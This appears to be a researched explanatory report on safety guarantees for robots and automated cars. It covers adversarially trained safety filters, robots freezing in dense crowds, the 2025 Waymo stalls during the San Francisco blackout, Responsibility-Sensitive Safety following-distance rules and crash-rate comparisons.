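ISAACS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, trains three neural networks by playing the game. One controls the robot, a second controls the disturbance and is trained to make the robot fail, and a third estimates the value. The disturbance network updates more often than the robot's, which preserves its advantage of moving second. The system also keeps a leaderboard of earlier versions of both players, so that the robot doesn't learn to beat only its latest opponent.

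Hsu and colleagues chose the five-coordinate race car because they could compare the networks with the exact solution. The learned value wrongly marked 1.4% of states as safe and 20.4% as unsafe. Against the exact worst-case disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states where a perfect controller would have succeeded. The learned adversary was too weak to make the controller fail in 12% of the states where it would fail in the true worst case, so simulated matches against that adversary would have wrongly marked those states as safe.

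They therefore built a filter that checks the networks' output instead of relying on it. Before accepting a proposed action, the filter simulates that action for one step, then the learned safety policy for the steps after it. It then computes every state the car could be in at each step, under any disturbance within the bound, while a simple controller holds the car near the simulated path. If none of those states is a failure, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, the car continues with the last plan that passed. A poor suggestion from the network can make the filter reject too many actions, but it can't make it accept an unsafe one.

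Hsu and colleagues prove that if the check passes, the car will stay safe for the whole lookahead period. The guarantee extends to all time if every possible path also ends in a region where the car can remain safe indefinitely. In tests from 395 starts against the exact worst-case disturbance, the filter with a lookahead of 50 steps, or five seconds, had no failures. A filter that played a single simulated match was safe in 99% of runs, and one that relied only on the learned value was safe in 94%. The tests used only starts from which the learned safety policy could succeed, so these two percentages may overstate how safe those filters are.

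The method approximates the car's motion with linear equations, and Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% to allow for the error. The guarantee for the filter they tested holds only if 5% is enough. The filter also intervenes more often than necessary. Hsu and colleagues called the added caution moderate, but Nguyen and colleagues, whose team included the same three researchers, later called it significant.

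### One simulated match at a time

Nguyen and colleagues returned to simulating a single match to avoid the added caution of the stricter check. Their gameplay filter simulates the proposed action followed by the learned safety policy, with a learned adversary attacking throughout. It accepts the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, which makes this a reach-avoid game. They reason that a strategy that beats the strongest opponent also beats every other opponent. This argument holds only if the learned adversary is the strongest, which nobody has proved.

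They tried the filter on two four-legged robots with 36 state variables. During training the adversary could push with up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. In the physical tests people tugged at the robots with a rope or sent them over uneven ground, which the training had not included. One of the robots, the Spirit S40, gave these results:

| Control | Runs without a fall, with tugging | Tugs withstood | Runs without a fall, uneven ground |
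|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| Filter using only the learned value | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |

The weakest tug that brought down the robot with the gameplay filter peaked at 52.7 newtons, slightly outside the bound. The filter that used only the learned value failed at 40 newtons, well within the bound. Filtering slowed the robot on uneven ground, where successful runs took 41.2 seconds on average, compared with 16.4 seconds without a filter.

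These results are good, but the people tugging at the robot weren't looking for its weaknesses. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary to defeat the finished filter, and the robot stayed safe in only 3% of 1,000 games. Under random disturbances within the same design bound, it had stayed safe in 84% or 89%, depending on how the disturbances were sampled. With 36 state variables, there is no exact solution to compare with, so nobody knows from how many of the 1,000 starting states a perfect controller could have kept the robot safe. Still, the difference between the two tests shows that random testing provides little evidence of safety against an opponent that learns.

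The same experiment shows that surviving one trained adversary does not rule out losing to a better one. The filter that used only the learned value stayed safe in 44% of games against the adversary trained to defeat it, but in only 10% against the adversary trained on the gameplay filter, because its own adversary had not found the best attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues write that, without stronger theoretical assurances, their method should not have sole control of a truly safety-critical system.

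*MAGICS* (2024) proves that a modified form of the adversarial training converges locally, meaning that it settles into an equilibrium if it starts near one. This makes training more dependable but doesn't prove that the resulting robot is safe. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) applies an ISAACS-style method to a simulated robot arm sharing a table with a simulated person. The policy trained against a worst-case person collided in 1.4% of 1,000 trials, compared with 28.5% without a safety layer. The simulated person in these trials was reaching for objects and not trying to cause collisions, so 1.4% is not a worst-case figure.

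*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of the robot's actions from observations such as camera images. This allows filters to handle failures that are hard to express as distances. But two more parts of the guarantee, the physics model and the definition of failure, now depend on training data. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial training to produce the kind of certificate functions described in the first section.

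Of these methods, only the exact solution and the stricter ISAACS filter prove safety against every opponent within the bound, and both proofs depend on the accuracy of their models and numerical approximations. The methods that enlarge DeepReach's tube give a high-probability guarantee, and the remaining results are empirical.

### Where to draw the bound

A filter can keep a robot safe but leave it bad at its task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) tested this with robots that compete in matches. Adding a learned safety filter to existing policies raised the share of safe runs by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Those policies had trained without the filter and kept proposing actions that it rejected. Policies that trained with the filter won 76.5% of their matches on average, so part of the poor performance comes from adding the filter after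 training.

Tian and colleagues accept that a filter which protects against any control a person might execute keeps people safe, but object that it intervenes so often that the robot makes little progress. They propose using a model of human behaviour to narrow the range of controls the filter guards against, which reintroduces the risk that the model is wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that worst-case safety needn't be overcautious, because "worst case" means the worst within a stated set, which designers choose. They compare this to the way engineers certify a lift for every load up to 300 kilograms, not for 95% of such loads, which is a promise people understand.

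The comparison works well for forces on a robot's body, but less well for people. A lift can weigh its passengers and stay still if they are too heavy, but a car can't stop a pedestrian from running faster than the speed assumed in the car's safety certificate. The designers can choose a narrow bound on human movement that people will sometimes exceed, or a wide one that covers everything a body can do. In a dense crowd, the wide bound may leave the robot with no safe move.

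## Why do cautious robots freeze in crowds?

A robot can run out of safe moves in a crowd whether it plans for the worst case or relies on forecasts of where people will walk. Its planner classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or hesitates, even though people could easily pass each other in the same space. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*, a term that also covers needless detours, some of them dangerous. In 2010, Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause traced the problem to planners that model the robot and the people around it independently of each other. Trautman and Patel (2020) restate this explanation in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*.

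### One pedestrian, then three

Suppose a pedestrian with a radius of 0.3 metres walks down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide, towards a robot 0.6 metres wide. The planner's uncertainty about the pedestrian's sideways position grows by 0.5 metres per second in each direction. After t seconds, the width that is certainly free on each side is

1.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 × t = 1.2 − 0.5 × t

The robot needs a gap of 0.6 metres, so from 1.2 seconds onwards it has no certified gap. After 2.4 seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere across the corridor. Yet if the pedestrian stepped 0.3 metres aside, one side would have 1.5 metres free, more than twice what the robot needs.

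The forecast restarts with each new sighting, so a gap reappears once the pedestrian is less than 1.2 seconds away. By then it is too late for a slow robot in the middle of the corridor, because it would have to move at least 0.6 metres sideways, which takes two seconds at 0.3 metres per second.

A better forecast would prevent this particular freeze, because a pedestrian who keeps walking straight leaves 1.2 metres on each side. Many researchers therefore worked on the forecasts. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes one approach, which caps the uncertainty on the grounds that the robot will soon look again and replan. With a cap of 0.3 metres, 0.9 metres stay free on each side and the robot gets through.

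Three such pedestrians, evenly spaced side by side, take up 1.8 of the 3 metres and leave four gaps of 0.3 metres each. The robot doesn't fit through any of them, even if the planner knows exactly where each pedestrian will walk. It can get through only if people make room for it. If two neighbours each move 0.2 metres away from the other, the gap between them widens to 0.7 metres and the robot can pass.

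Trautman and Krause made the stronger claim that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's paths perfectly, and Trautman gives a short argument for it. A planner chooses the robot's path to minimise the sum of the path's length and penalties for collisions. With perfect knowledge, the planner has no forecast to average over, so the sum depends only on the robot's path and the fixed paths of the n people. As n grows in a room of fixed size, the people's paths fill the floor, and the sum rises steadily for even the best route. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because it spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor.

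In this argument, "perfect knowledge" means knowing where each person will walk regardless of what the robot does. The argument does not apply to forecasts that include how people would respond to each path the robot might take, because those forecasts would show people stepping aside. It also doesn't give the density at which freezing begins, and better forecasts may help a lot below that density. *DenseCAvoid* (2020) reports that adding forecasts of pedestrians' motion to a learned navigation policy reduced freezing by up to 48%. That result is hard to reconcile with Trautman's statement that individual predictions have little to do with the problem, although at least half of the freezing remained.

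### Planning for everyone at once

If people's paths depend on the robot's, a planner has to represent that dependence. Trautman does this by treating the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicting all the paths together. He rejects the alternative of predicting what the crowd will do given each path the robot might take, because it treats the crowd as something the robot can control, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

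His method, *interacting Gaussian processes*, starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case smooth paths across the floor. It has an average path and a measure of how far the real path may stray from it at each moment. Observed positions narrow the distribution, and so does a likely destination, which the method treats as an uncertain sighting in the future. The method then multiplies the separate forecasts together with an interaction term ψ:

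p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · p(f_R | z_R) · p(f_1 | z_1) · … · p(f_n | z_n)

Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, z stands for the observations so far, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term is itself a product, with one factor for every pair of agents at every time step:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two agents at that moment, h sets how much space they keep and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two are in the same place, about 0.4 if they are h apart, and 0.99 if they are three times h apart. Any combination of paths in which two agents come too close therefore becomes very improbable, while combinations in which everyone gives way a little remain likely.

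The plan is the most probable combination of paths. The robot takes the next step of its own path in that combination, observes what people do, and replans. In practice, the planner draws many random paths from each agent's separate forecast, groups them into joint samples, and weights each sample by ψ. Sampling suits the problem because two people who meet head-on can pass on either side, so the distribution has more than one peak.

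The robot and the pedestrian each give way less when the forecast keeps them closer to their preferred paths. A simple example covers only the moment when the two draw level. Both start from the middle of the corridor, and their sideways positions are normally distributed. In the most probable combination of positions that keeps them a given distance apart, their displacements are in proportion to their variances. If the pedestrian's standard deviation is half the robot's, the pedestrian's variance is a quarter of the robot's, so the robot moves four times as far. To end up 0.75 metres apart, the robot moves 0.6 metres and the pedestrian 0.15.

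In the terms of the first section, this is a model of reactive agents whose rule stays fixed.

Later work changed the interaction term. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) argues that a fixed avoidance distance is too generic, because how flexible people are with each other may vary from pair to pair. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) learns the interaction from recordings of pedestrians. Trautman and Patel remove the tuned constants and compute the interaction from the forecasts.

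### The Caltech dining hall

Trautman tested the method in a student dining hall at Caltech, where people crossed in all directions between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd at no more than 0.3 metres per second. It had a tablet for a face and a sun hat, partly because diners had overlooked an earlier, shorter version. Three pairs of overhead cameras tracked everyone, and the planners accounted for the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Signs at the entrances warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave.

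The 488 runs compared four planners and human drivers. Six people drove the robot by remote control in 85 runs. A reactive planner, used in 80 runs, projected motion half a second ahead along a straight line and chose the fastest speed that kept the probability of a collision below 0.3. Another planner forecast people's paths with the full model but didn't account for their reactions to the robot. The remaining two used interacting Gaussian processes, one with a single destination per person and one with several possible destinations learned from the hall.

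Trautman walked behind the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. Each run stopped this way counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Attempted runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecasts, no cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

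The planner that used simpler forecasts but modeled cooperation did better than the one that used the full forecasts without modeling cooperation. This is the study's best evidence that modeling cooperation matters more than the accuracy of individual forecasts.

The size of the difference is less certain, because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. The noncooperative planner made 46% of its runs in the four busiest density bands, while the best cooperative planner made 19% of its runs there. If the best cooperative planner had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds and failed at its own rate in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. For the simpler cooperative planner, the figure would be about 42%. This adjustment reduces the best cooperative planner's advantage from a factor of three to a factor of two. Some bands also contain fewer than ten runs.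 The person who decided when to stop the robot had also designed the planners, though he says he tried to behave the same way in every run.

Much of the noncooperative planner's trouble came from detours. It found no way through the middle, so it crept along the edge of the area and got too close to the walls. The runs it finished were reasonably quick, because it mostly finished when the crowd happened to leave an opening. The reactive planner froze more literally, hardly moving in dense crowds until the hall emptied. It completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

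In the runs it completed, the best cooperative planner was nearly as fast as the human drivers at most densities. Above 0.8 people per square metre, where diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all five of its runs were unsafe, as were 11 of 14 for the simpler cooperative planner. The human drivers also found those crowds extremely difficult, although nobody had to stop them. Cooperation can only rearrange free space, and four people abreast in the 3-metre corridor leave a total of 0.6 metres, so the robot would fit only if everybody touched.

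### Later tests

Researchers soon accepted the need for cooperation. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls a model of joint avoidance a prerequisite for moving through dense crowds, and *Frozone* (2020) says that beyond a certain density it is hard to eliminate freezing without people's cooperation. *Frozone* mostly avoids the problem by predicting where pedestrians are likely to box the robot in and steering around that area, which works if there is somewhere else to go.

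Trautman and Patel compared several planners on recordings of a crowd outside a university building in Zurich. They deleted one pedestrian from the recording, gave the robot that person's start and destination, and replayed everyone else. A path was always available because a person had walked it. The table shows 181 runs of about 10 metres each. The threshold of 0.21 metres is the smallest distance between any two people in the recording.

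| Planner | Came closer than 0.21 m | Path over 1.25 times as long as the person's |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded people | 0% | – |
| New interaction model | 5% | 1% |
| Same, with straight-line forecasts | 8% | 8% |
| Same interaction model, searched by random sampling | 17% | 62% |
| Dynamic window (a widely used reactive planner) | 24% | 48% |
| Learned policy trained on simulated crowds | 17% | 1% |

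The fourth row shows that the interaction model alone does not explain the best planner's performance. The planner in that row scored paths with the same model, but it chose the highest-scoring of 100,000 random combinations. It took long detours even more often than the reactive planner, which does not model cooperation. Combinations in which everyone gives way are rare among random samples, so a planner can have the right model and still freeze because it never finds them.

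The comparison also showed that tests with simulated people can make a robot look safer than it is. The random-sampling planner had no collisions in a standard crowd simulator, and the learned policy had none in its developers' own tests. Trautman and Patel attributed this to simulated people who yield too easily. When they retrained the learned policy in a simulated corridor with 15 people, it froze, and 71% of its paths were more than 1.25 times as long as the person's. With 5 people in the corridor, it came too close to them in 21% of runs.

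Some tests replay recordings of real pedestrians, with one pedestrian deleted and the robot put in their place. The recorded people can't yield to the robot, but they had already made room for the deleted pedestrian, and the robot passes the test by finding that room. Trautman and Patel conclude that such tests can show that a planner will probably fail in a real crowd, but not that it will work there.

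### When someone does not make room

A plan that counts on cooperation is unsafe when someone doesn't cooperate, and even the most probable combination of paths may be far from certain. If pedestrians step aside in nine out of ten such meetings, a planner that relies on the most probable outcome heads for the gap every time and is wrong one time in ten. A designer could add a statistical safety margin, but it would be based on how people behave now.

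Trautman replies that the observations take precedence. As the robot approaches a person who keeps walking straight, the forecast assigns a higher probability to the person continuing, and the plan relies more on the robot to avoid a collision. This helps if the robot still has time and space to move. In the three-person corridor it has no space, so it can only stop or back away.

People may also have their own reasons not to move. One diner noticed the robot turning on the spot to look for a way out, and kept stepping in front of it for fun. The study pools about three months of runs, so it can't show whether regular diners became more or less willing to make room as they got used to the robot.

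### Being at rest before contact

In an *inevitable collision state*, a concept from Fraichard and Asama, the robot will collide whatever it does. The car in the first section was in one when it could no longer stop in time. A robot that never enters such a state never collides. Trautman thought the idea didn't apply to his dining hall because it requires knowing what people will do. Replacing that knowledge with an action bound doesn't help in a crowd. If people may walk in any direction, someone can always corner a slow robot and walk into it, so nearly every state counts as an inevitable collision state.

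*Passive safety* asks for less. The robot must be at rest before any contact happens, so people may bump into the robot but the robot never drives into them. Suppose the robot moves at speed v and brakes at rate b, and people move at no more than w. It takes v/b seconds to stop, so the clear distance to the nearest person must be more than

v² / 2b + w × v / b

The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is how far a person can move toward it while it stops. Trautman's robot took about half a second to stop from 0.3 metres per second. If people move at up to 2 metres per second, it needs 1.08 metres of clear space, which it would almost never have in a crowd of one person per square metre. If the robot travelled at 0.1 metres per second with the same brakes, it would need only 0.34 metres. It could then keep creeping forward where it would have to stand still at the higher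 speed, but the 6-metre trip would take at least 60 seconds instead of 20.

This guarantee doesn't depend on people cooperating, so it can work alongside a cooperative planner. The planner proposes a path through a gap that people will probably open, and a safety filter brakes if the clear distance gets too short. A wrong guess about cooperation then delays the robot but doesn't make it drive into anyone. The weakness from the crossing game remains, because people who learn that the robot always stops have less reason to make room for it.

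Passive safety also assumes that a stationary robot does no harm. That is reasonable in a dining hall, but a car that stops on a motorway or in the path of an ambulance can get people killed without touching anyone. Smith, a law scholar, makes this point in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. An automated car that can't continue should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, and Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should set a minimum requirement for what counts as one. In his view, a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation if it pauses in an active lane in a way no human driver would.

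### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets and junctions with their hazard lights flashing. The company had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*).

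Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. If this account is right, the blackout is no evidence for the freezing robot theorem, because the cars' delays did not come from predicting what other drivers might do. It does show that cautious vehicles can worsen congestion when many of them stop at once. The account comes from the company itself, which did not say how many cars got stuck or for how long.

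Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 5 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and says that they worked in smaller outages. Each check may well have made an individual crossing safer, but one event triggered them across the whole fleet. Smith noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car could require moving another first.

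At 5:46 that evening, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine headed to an active fire, as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports. Waymo paused its service at about 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told Lurie that all the reported locations were clear. The car would have passed a test that counted only collisions, even though it blocked a fire engine.

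Waymo resumed service the next day and began giving its cars information about power outages so they would cross dark junctions more decisively. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to demand proof that the fleet could also cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff.

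Information about power cuts doesn't help with other causes of a stall. Around the July 2026 holiday, robotaxis idling in San Francisco gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, a storm flooded streets in the city, several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended service there again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

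## What do driving safety rules assume about other drivers?

Traffic rules determine who should give way on a road, so a safety guarantee can assume that other people follow them. The best-known guarantee of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care.

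Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee that a car will never cause a collision and will make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them steers into it, and a rule against being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS rests on five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is blocked, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

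### The following distance

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it can then brake at b_r or harder. The rule assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

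Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, by which time it is doing 21 m/s, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be

10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres, which is 5 metres more than the certified gap. A rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² would hit the stopped car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with more than 20 metres to spare. So a false assumption doesn't always lead to a crash, but the proof no longer rules one out.

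When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make a *proper response*, which means braking at b_r or harder, starting within ρ seconds, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that starts with a safe gap never hits the front car, because every proper response ends without a collision. In the terms of the first section, b_f is an action bound and braking is the fallback policy. This part of RSS assumes only that the front driver brakes no harder than b_f and does not reverse.

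### From two cars to a whole road

Cars that drive side by side have no gap lengthwise, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes that both cars may drift towards each other during the response time and will then correct. Suppose each car starts with no sideways speed, accelerates towards the other at 1 m/s² for the same half-second response time, and then corrects at 1 m/s². Each car moves 0.25 metres, so the two can pass with a gap of half a metre plus a small margin.

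If a rule had to allow for the worst that another driver could do, no such distance would be enough. An oncoming car that accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² moves 2 metres across the road in one second. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 40 metres in that time. Stopping doesn't help, because the driver can hit a stationary car too. A reachability filter that assumed this worst case would rule out driving on ordinary two-way roads, as well as overtaking.

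RSS avoids this by assuming that other drivers do what they should. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user makes the proper response, no collisions occur, even at junctions and where vehicles block the view. They call this "utopia". The proof considers cars in pairs. That approach failed in the three-vehicle pursuit game described earlier, but it works here because the rules are designed never to give a car conflicting duties. For example, they don't require a driver to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind, since that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

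*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check that no collisions occur in the lengthwise direction. A checked proof confirms the algebra, but it doesn't show that other drivers will follow the rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will follow the rules exactly at all times.

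### Not to blame, but still in a collision

RSS holds a road user responsible for a collision if they failed to make the proper response. For example, if a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green, the car may drive at normal speed and assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop and is hit, the car isn't responsible.

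In the step-out example from the first section, if pedestrians stepped out against a red light ten times as often as before, the fleet could go from 10 collisions a day to 100 without being responsible for any of them. A regulator who counted only the collisions the fleet was responsible for would see no change, even though more people would be hurt.

A collision can happen without anyone in it being responsible. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the follower couldn't see. RSS lets the follower assume that the car in front was keeping its own safe distance from whatever was ahead. If that assumption is false and the follower has no room to swerve, it may hit the stationary vehicle, while the driver who swerved, who is most at fault, is not part of the crash.

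The fifth rule reduces the number of such collisions by requiring a car to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its duties to others. But under RSS, the car plans that action by predicting that the offending driver will keep the same acceleration or, if braking, keep slowing at the same rate until they stop. The plan isn't guaranteed to work if that driver reacts or deliberately interferes.

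The rules can also reward people who break them. A car must brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian does not have right of way. At 10 m/s, with the parameters above, a car can stop within 20.4 metres, so a pedestrian who knows this can step out 21 metres ahead and make it stop every time. Pedestrians have the same incentive in Millard-Ball's crossing game, but here the rules also set the distance.

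Drivers can exploit the following distance in the same way. If someone puts a 5-metre car in the middle of the 40.4-metre gap, 17.7 metres remain on each side. To restore its full gap, the automated car has to fall back 22.7 metres, which delays it by about 1.1 seconds and opens up space for the next driver. One such delay is trivial, but in heavy traffic it could recur all day. The proof of utopia doesn't account for these delays because it assumes that everyone complies, in which case nobody would cut in like this.

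### Who decides what is reasonable?

The choice of b_f trades safety against usefulness. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car in the example needs a gap of 65.4 metres, as if the front car were already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, describes its values as suggestions open for discussion.

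The engineering body IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on these assumptions, in April 2022. In an overview from that January, IEEE (2022) defines *reasonably foreseeable* behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview lists the quantities that a safety model must bound in several common situations. The model must bound how hard the vehicle ahead brakes when the car is following it. When the car is beside another vehicle, the quantities include that vehicle's sideways speed and acceleration. The situations also include people crossing against a signal, so reasonably foreseeable behaviour includes some unlawful behaviour.

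The overview gives the bounds as symbols rather than numbers, and a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find their values. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system.

In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would make the example's gap 45.4 metres. A United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems counts any braking above 5 m/s² by the system as an emergency manoeuvre. The walking-speed studies that IEEE collected show how hard it is to choose a bound on people's behaviour. Average speeds at crossings were between 1.5 and 1.93 m/s, but one maximum was 12.4 m/s, about as fast as the best sprinters run.

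Researchers also take parameter values from recorded traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) cites parameter studies on German motorways and a calibration from naturalistic driving data. *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting method, infers braking and acceleration limits from the past movements of nearby road users, partly to avoid excessive caution.

Recorded braking shows how hard people chose to brake, which can be much less than their cars can do. If nobody in a recording brakes harder than 5 m/s², a fitted bound of 5 would cut the gap in the example from 40.4 to 25.4 metres, but a driver could exceed that bound in the first real emergency. Any bound taken from recordings also depends on people not starting to behave in new ways.

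### Brakes, ice and missed cars

Much of the published criticism concerns physics. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) report on a project in which Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, helped test and improve RSS. They found that the distance formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it misses collisions that happen before they stop.

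Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with the other values as before. The rear car stops so much sooner that the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and it gains 1.9 metres on the front car before their speeds match. If the gap is shorter than that, the cars collide. The original proof is valid because it assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car, but a developer who uses the formula outside that case gets a false guarantee. Koopman and colleagues provide a corrected equation.

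Their other objections are harder to fix. The rear car can't know what brakes or tyres the front car has, and may not know the state of its own. If worn brakes slow it at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it needs 58.8 metres in the original example, a larger error than the one from underestimating the front car's braking. Ice, slopes and bends also change the figures, sometimes mid-stop. A single distance long enough for an icy hill would be so long on a dry, flat road that few people would want the car.

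Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with strict bounds and its own proof, so that cautious distances apply only where they are needed. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified which set it is in. If it mistakes ice for wet tarmac, it relies on the wrong proof. Similarly, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car can't be sure of keeping the first rule if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

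*ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative, which it says is desirable for safety guarantees on the road but unhelpful when searching for dangerous test scenarios. Mobileye's follow-up paper *Vision Zero* (2019) responds to concerns about traffic flow by claiming that RSS could nearly eliminate crashes without reducing throughput, but this claim depends on full compliance.

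### Counting crashes instead

Another way to judge a car's safety is to count its crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did this for Waymo in a July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The preprint compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, using data from 2021 through 2024.

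Companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the US road safety regulator, while people report only about half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They included doubtful cases, which makes Waymo's record look worse. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
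|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with known injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The result depends on the researchers' judgement, because they excluded 308 other driverless Waymo reports as too minor. But Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 139 of those reports, or 45%, were crashes that people would have reported, which seems unlikely. The mix of cities doesn't explain the gap either, since the reduction is still 67% when human drivers' miles are weighted to match Waymo's.

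The results for individual cities are less certain. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this figure is based on two crashes. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other places outside Waymo's area. The injury comparison favours Waymo partly because nearly half of its crashed cars were empty. The study excluded motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.

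Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so other companies can't be compared in this way. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

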